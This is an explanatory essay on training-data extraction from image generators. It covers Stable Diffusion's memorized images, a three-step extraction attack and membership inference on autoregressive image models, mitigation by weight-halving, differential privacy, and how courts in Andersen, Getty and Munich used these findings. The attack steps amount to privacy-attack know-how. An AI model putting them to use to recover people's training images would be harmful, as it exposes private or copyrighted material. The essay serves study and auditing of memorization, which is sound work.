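*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists the main image generators as of 1 October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, Google's Nano Banana Pro, Midjourney V8.2 and FLUX 3. There seems to be no published extraction test of any of them, so nobody can say whether they leak more or fewer training images than Stable Diffusion v1.

The closest published work is *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), which describes tests of widely used generators in March 2026, with prompts about hundreds of fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. The tests measured how often each service refused and how often it drew something recognizable. These results don't measure extraction, because a generator can draw a recognizable celebrity without copying any one photograph, as Stable Diffusion did with Barack Obama.

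Such guardrails would also complicate an extraction test. If a service refuses a prompt or blocks the generated image, the auditor sees no copy, even though the model may have memorized one. The test would show what the service lets through, which is what matters to an ordinary user, but it would be poor evidence of what the model has memorized.

The clique filter would still work on a commercial service, because it needs only the generated images. Cost would limit the search. At an assumed price of 4 cents per image, generating 500 images for each of 1,000 captions would cost \$20,000, and the full run of 175 million images would cost \$7 million. Confirming the copies would be harder, because an outsider usually can't check undisclosed training data. A reverse image search can find a matching picture on the web. An exact match to a distinctive photograph would be much stronger evidence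 of copying than a resemblance between two furnished rooms.

### Models that build a picture token by token

Not all new image generators are diffusion models. An image autoregressive model works more like a language model. An encoder first turns each training picture into a sequence of tokens, which for images are codes that each stand for a small piece of visual content. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it:

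$$p(x)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

Here $t_n$ is the $n$-th of the picture's $N$ tokens. To generate a picture, the model produces the tokens in order and a decoder turns them into pixels.

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested three families of these models, all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. RAR produces one token at a time. VAR produces a grid of tokens at each step, starting with a coarse version of the picture and adding detail. MAR produces tokens in batches and uses a small diffusion model to fill in their values.

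Their attack borrows from work on language models, which often complete a memorized passage when given its opening words. It has three steps:

1. Feed each training image to the model and have it predict all the tokens in one pass, with the correct earlier tokens supplied. Keep the five images in each class with the fewest errors, which gives 5,000 candidates per model.
2. Give the model the first few tokens of each candidate and let it generate the rest, always taking the most likely token.
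3. Decode the result and count it as extracted if its SSCD score against the original is at least 0.75.

(For MAR, the team adapted the first two steps because its tokens are not drawn from a fixed list.)

The attack extracted 698 images from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H, the largest model in each family. It extracted none from the smaller versions. Kowalczuk and colleagues report that the method reproduced no images from ImageNet's validation set, which the models had not been trained on. This control suggests that the opening tokens alone don't contain enough information to produce a match.

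Even so, an attacker could not use this method to recover an unknown picture, because it requires the complete training image to select a candidate and then supplies part of that image to the model. In VAR, the model starts from the opening tokens, which are a coarse version of the whole picture. The attack therefore falls outside the 2023 definition of extraction and is closer to reconstruction, like Carlini and colleagues' test with half-masked pictures.

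For this reason, the 698 images from VAR-d30 can't be compared directly with the 94 from Stable Diffusion. Kowalczuk and colleagues compare the two attacks and stress that theirs needed only 5,000 generated images instead of 175 million, but much of that reduction comes from using the training images to choose the candidates. The two studies also used different measures of similarity and very different training sets. A fair test would be to give a diffusion model trained on ImageNet the same share of each picture and count how many it completed.

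The team's membership inference results are better evidence that these models leak more than diffusion models. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, their attack identified 94.6 percent of VAR-d30's training images, while the best result for any diffusion model they tested was 6.4 percent. Because these attacks were tailored to each kind of model, the team also tried one simple test on both. It beat guessing on the autoregressive models but not on the diffusion models. The tailored attack's success depends heavily on model size. VAR-d30 has 2.1 billion parameters, and for the smallest VAR model, with 310 million, the attack identified only 3.1 percent of training images.

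In *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) repeated the extraction test with the same code. They then looked for neurons that responded much more strongly to one training image than to the others, halved the weights of the most selective ones and reran the test.

| Model | First test | Repeat | Repeat with weights halved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
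| VAR-d30 | 698 | 672 | 110 |
| RAR-XXL | 36 | 75 | 26 |
| MAR-H | 5 | not tested | not tested |

The repeat found nearly the same number of images for VAR-d30 but twice as many for RAR-XXL. Kasliwal and colleagues explain that the original team had split the work across several machines, which left out some images, so the first figure for RAR-XXL is probably too low.

Halving the weights prevented most of the extraction from VAR-d30 with a modest loss of quality. The model's FID, a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ overall from real ones, rose from 1.97 to 2.58. For RAR-XXL, it rose from 1.48 to 5.12, so part of the drop in extraction from 75 to 26 may have occurred because the damaged model was worse at completing any picture. Running the altered models on ordinary images with the same opening tokens would show how much of the drop was specific to memorized images.

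## What a count of extracted images can support

The 2023 count shows that Stable Diffusion v1.4 can reproduce at least about a hundred of its training images almost exactly when given a suitable prompt. Lawyers on both sides of copyright disputes have cited the result for broader claims than it supports, some as proof that Stable Diffusion stores its training images and others as proof that it almost never copies.

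### Why the count is a minimum

The true number is probably higher, because Carlini and colleagues tried the captions of only about 0.2 percent of the 160 million training images. The filter also misses captions that return a copy only rarely, and their definition leaves out partial copies.

Carlini (2025) explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that he wanted a lower bound nobody could refute, even if that meant missing many copies. He gives a similar warning about the GPT-2 study, which some people cite as evidence that language models memorize only about 600 passages out of billions. The number is that low because the researchers had to check each candidate by hand.

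### Why the rate does not extend to all the training images

About one in 3,300 of the captions tested led to a copy. The tested captions belonged to the most duplicated training images, so the rate for the other 99.8 percent is probably much lower. Applying the one-in-3,300 rate to the whole training set would give about 49,000 extractable images, which is probably a large overestimate.

All 10,000 attempts to extract unusual images failed, but even if those images had been a random sample, the full training set could still contain about 48,000 extractable images.

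A proper estimate would need captions from every level of duplication. An auditor could sort the training images into bands by their number of near-duplicates, test a random sample from each band and compute

$$\hat{N}=\sum_b N_b\,\frac{k_b}{n_b}$$

where $N_b$ is the number of images in band $b$, $n_b$ is the number of captions tested and $k_b$ is the number that led to a copy. The original search covered only the top of this range. Covering the rest would be expensive, because rare copies require large samples. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate in a band is below one in a million, an auditor would have to test about 3 million captions without finding a copy. At 500 images each, that is 1.5 billion images, or nearly nine times the original run. Even then, the estimate would leave out partial copies and any that the filter missed.

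### What the researchers concluded

Carlini and colleagues recommended that developers remove duplicates from their training data, avoid training for too long, and audit their models with this attack or another method. They also recommended that developers use training methods with provable privacy guarantees once these become practical, and that people stop assuming synthetic images protect the privacy of the training data.

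The evidence for the last recommendation is strong, because a few confirmed copies are enough to disprove a general guarantee. These copies don't show that any particular set of synthetic images leaks private data, so an audit is still needed.

The provable guarantee they had in mind is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. In its simplest form, it requires

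$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set of possible outcomes $S$ and any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example. $M$ is the training procedure, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. The usual method limits each image's influence on every training update and then adds noise.

When the team tried training with differential privacy on CIFAR-10, training failed even with $\varepsilon$ at 50 or more. At 50, the guarantee would allow a probability to change by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, which is almost no protection. The team notes that other researchers had trained small diffusion models this way without much loss of quality. Developers would also need to remove duplicates first, because the guarantee covers one example at a time, and for a picture with 100 copies in the training set the exponent becomes $100\,\varepsilon$.

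The team also tested an audit for developers that takes less computation. They added images of random noise, called canaries, to the training data, held back others, and checked whether the trained model had a lower loss on the canaries it had seen. Some canaries reached the highest measurable score after appearing only twice. This shows that the model retained information about them, but not that anyone could extract them.

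Carlini and colleagues warned that models may leak more training data as they improve. During training on CIFAR-10, the share of training images that membership inference identified rose from 7 percent to nearly 100 percent as image quality improved. But the better models had also trained for longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of higher quality from the effect of seeing the same images more times. Removing near-duplicates from the training data has since reduced copying in larger models, which suggests that better models don't necessarily leak more.

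"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" leaves open whether large generators produce new images or mostly copy and blend their training data. Extracting a hundred images can't answer this, because an image blended from several sources would fail the test for a near-exact copy. In a footnote, the paper calls its definition of memorization "very restricted" and mentions, without taking a side, an active debate about whether such memorization implies that models "contain" their training data.

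### How lawyers have used the count

One legal filing presents the result as only 109 near-copies (the uncorrected total) among 175 million generated images. Carlini objects that the count should be compared with 350,000, the number of captions, because the team generated 500 images from each one. If the team had generated 5,000 images per caption and found the same copies, the filing's method would have made the same model look ten times safer.

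He adds that even the figure of 350,000 could be misleading, because a study motivated by copyright might have searched differently and found much more. This is plausible mainly because such a study could count partial copies. The team's interest in private information doesn't explain the low count, because the search ranked captions by duplication, not by whether the picture showed a person.

Another filing quotes the paper's statement that diffusion models are "explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". Carlini says this describes the mathematical objective, in contrast to how GANs are trained. Developers don't want a generator that only returns its training images.

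In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists is suing several companies over Stable Diffusion. An August 2024 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California records how both sides used the 2023 paper. The artists cited it to support their claim that version 1.4 could reproduce protected expression from each of their registered works in LAION-5B. DeviantArt, a defendant whose image tool used that version, replied that the model could not plausibly reproduce any of the artists' works, because the researchers had found only 109 near-copies among 350,000 heavily duplicated images.

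Both arguments go too far. Extracting about a hundred images doesn't show that the model can reproduce every registered work. DeviantArt is right that a less duplicated image is less likely to be memorized, but that doesn't rule out copying of a particular work, especially since infringement doesn't require a near-exact copy.

Judge William Orrick let the artists' copyright claims proceed without resolving the dispute. The defendants had asked him to dismiss the case before any evidence had been heard, so he had to accept the artists' factual allegations as true. He wrote that the paper was only one part of what made the copyright claims plausible, and declined to reject them based on the defendants' reading of its sample and results.

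The paper didn't help the artists with a separate claim about the removal of copyright information, such as signatures and watermarks. Orrick dismissed that claim. He held that it required identical copies, and the artists' only allegations of identical outputs came from researchers' experiments, none of which involved the artists' own works.

The artists also relied on a statement by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate any of those". The statement can't be true if "recreate" means producing near-exact copies. Two gigabytes divided among 160 million images leaves 12.5 bytes for each, while the compressed grid that Stable Diffusion uses for one picture contains 16,384 numbers. But the model could still store a few images in detail. If each took 20 kilobytes, 107 pictures would need only about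 2 megabytes, or 0.1 percent of the file.

Getty Images, a photo agency, also cited the paper in its American case against Stability AI, as evidence that Stable Diffusion sometimes memorizes and regenerates training images. Carlini calls the claim technically accurate but doubts that it helps Getty much, because his team found no Getty images among the copies.

### Whether a model is a copy of what it has memorized

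In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under American copyright law. The Copyright Act defines copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". A film on a disc meets this definition even though nobody can watch it without a player. They argue that a model also meets it if a prompt can make the model return a near-exact copy of a photograph.

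When a model reproduces Ann Graham Lotz's portrait from her name, the details must come from the model, because the name is far too short to encode them. This answers the main objection, which is that the copying happens only when someone supplies the right prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen compared such copying to finding a newspaper article in the length of a toothpick by measuring the toothpick precisely enough and choosing the right code. His comparison works only when the instructions contain the article.

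Cooper and Grimmelmann separate copying from infringement. A copy may be licensed or protected as fair use, or the similarity may be in elements that copyright doesn't cover. In the Lotz portrait, much of the obvious likeness is in her face and hair, while the photographer's copyright covers choices such as lighting and framing. A pixel distance of 0.031 doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from each.

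European courts have disagreed about whether models contain copies. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, contrast two rulings from November 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs, while the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that the German court relied heavily on computer science research and the British court on expert testimony.

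In the British ruling, the court found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works", meaning Getty's (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). This contradicts the extraction result less directly than it may seem to. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty didn't argue that the model stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Farmaki writes in a commentary on the judgment that there was no evidence of memorization in the case.

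The judge also described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features. That description is hard to apply to the Lotz portrait, unless a pattern can be detailed enough to reproduce a particular photograph. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which agrees with the ruling, identifies memorization as the main objection of the ruling's critics. The decision may not be final, since Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal.

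American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper expect them to say yes only for works that are straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. (Lemley discloses that he previously represented defendants in several AI cases, including *Andersen*.)

Under this approach, Stable Diffusion could be a copy of some training images and not others. The Lotz portrait would be a strong candidate for a copied image, because prompting the model with her name is enough to produce it. A picture that appears for one seed in 50, and only with its full training caption, would be harder to classify. In either case, the total of 107 extracted images would matter much less than a test of the work in dispute.

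### When removing one image changes nothing

Other researchers have studied how much a generated image depends on any one item in the training data. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a study by Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who developed a way to regenerate an image as though one piece of the training data had never existed. They found that with large training sets, no single piece made a significant difference, an effect they call attribution decay. In one demonstration, they used a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists to show how a generated image would have looked if any one of the artists had been left out.

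An extracted image could be a near-exact copy of a training photograph without depending on any single file. Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Removing one file would leave at least 99 others, so the model would probably still reproduce the picture. To test whether the output depends on the photograph, a researcher would have to remove all the near-duplicates together.

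Extractable images are also rare, so a study of typical outputs could easily miss them. An output that draws on thousands of training images may barely change when one of them is removed from the training set, even if the same model has memorized a few heavily duplicated images.

Yavuz describes a possible legal argument that an output can't infringe the copyright in an image if the output would be the same without that image in the training data. Duplication weakens this argument because other files may show the same copyrighted work. In Yavuz's example, a model trained without David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* might still learn to produce something similar from parodies and other pictures that include it. Dai calls such scenarios speculative, but they show why removing one file, or even everything an artist published, may not remove the work.

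The three unduplicated images recovered from Imagen would be a better test of how far attribution decay extends. If each really appeared only once, removing it from the training set should stop the model from reproducing it. That result would show that a single image can still affect what a model generates, even in a training set of hundreds of millions.
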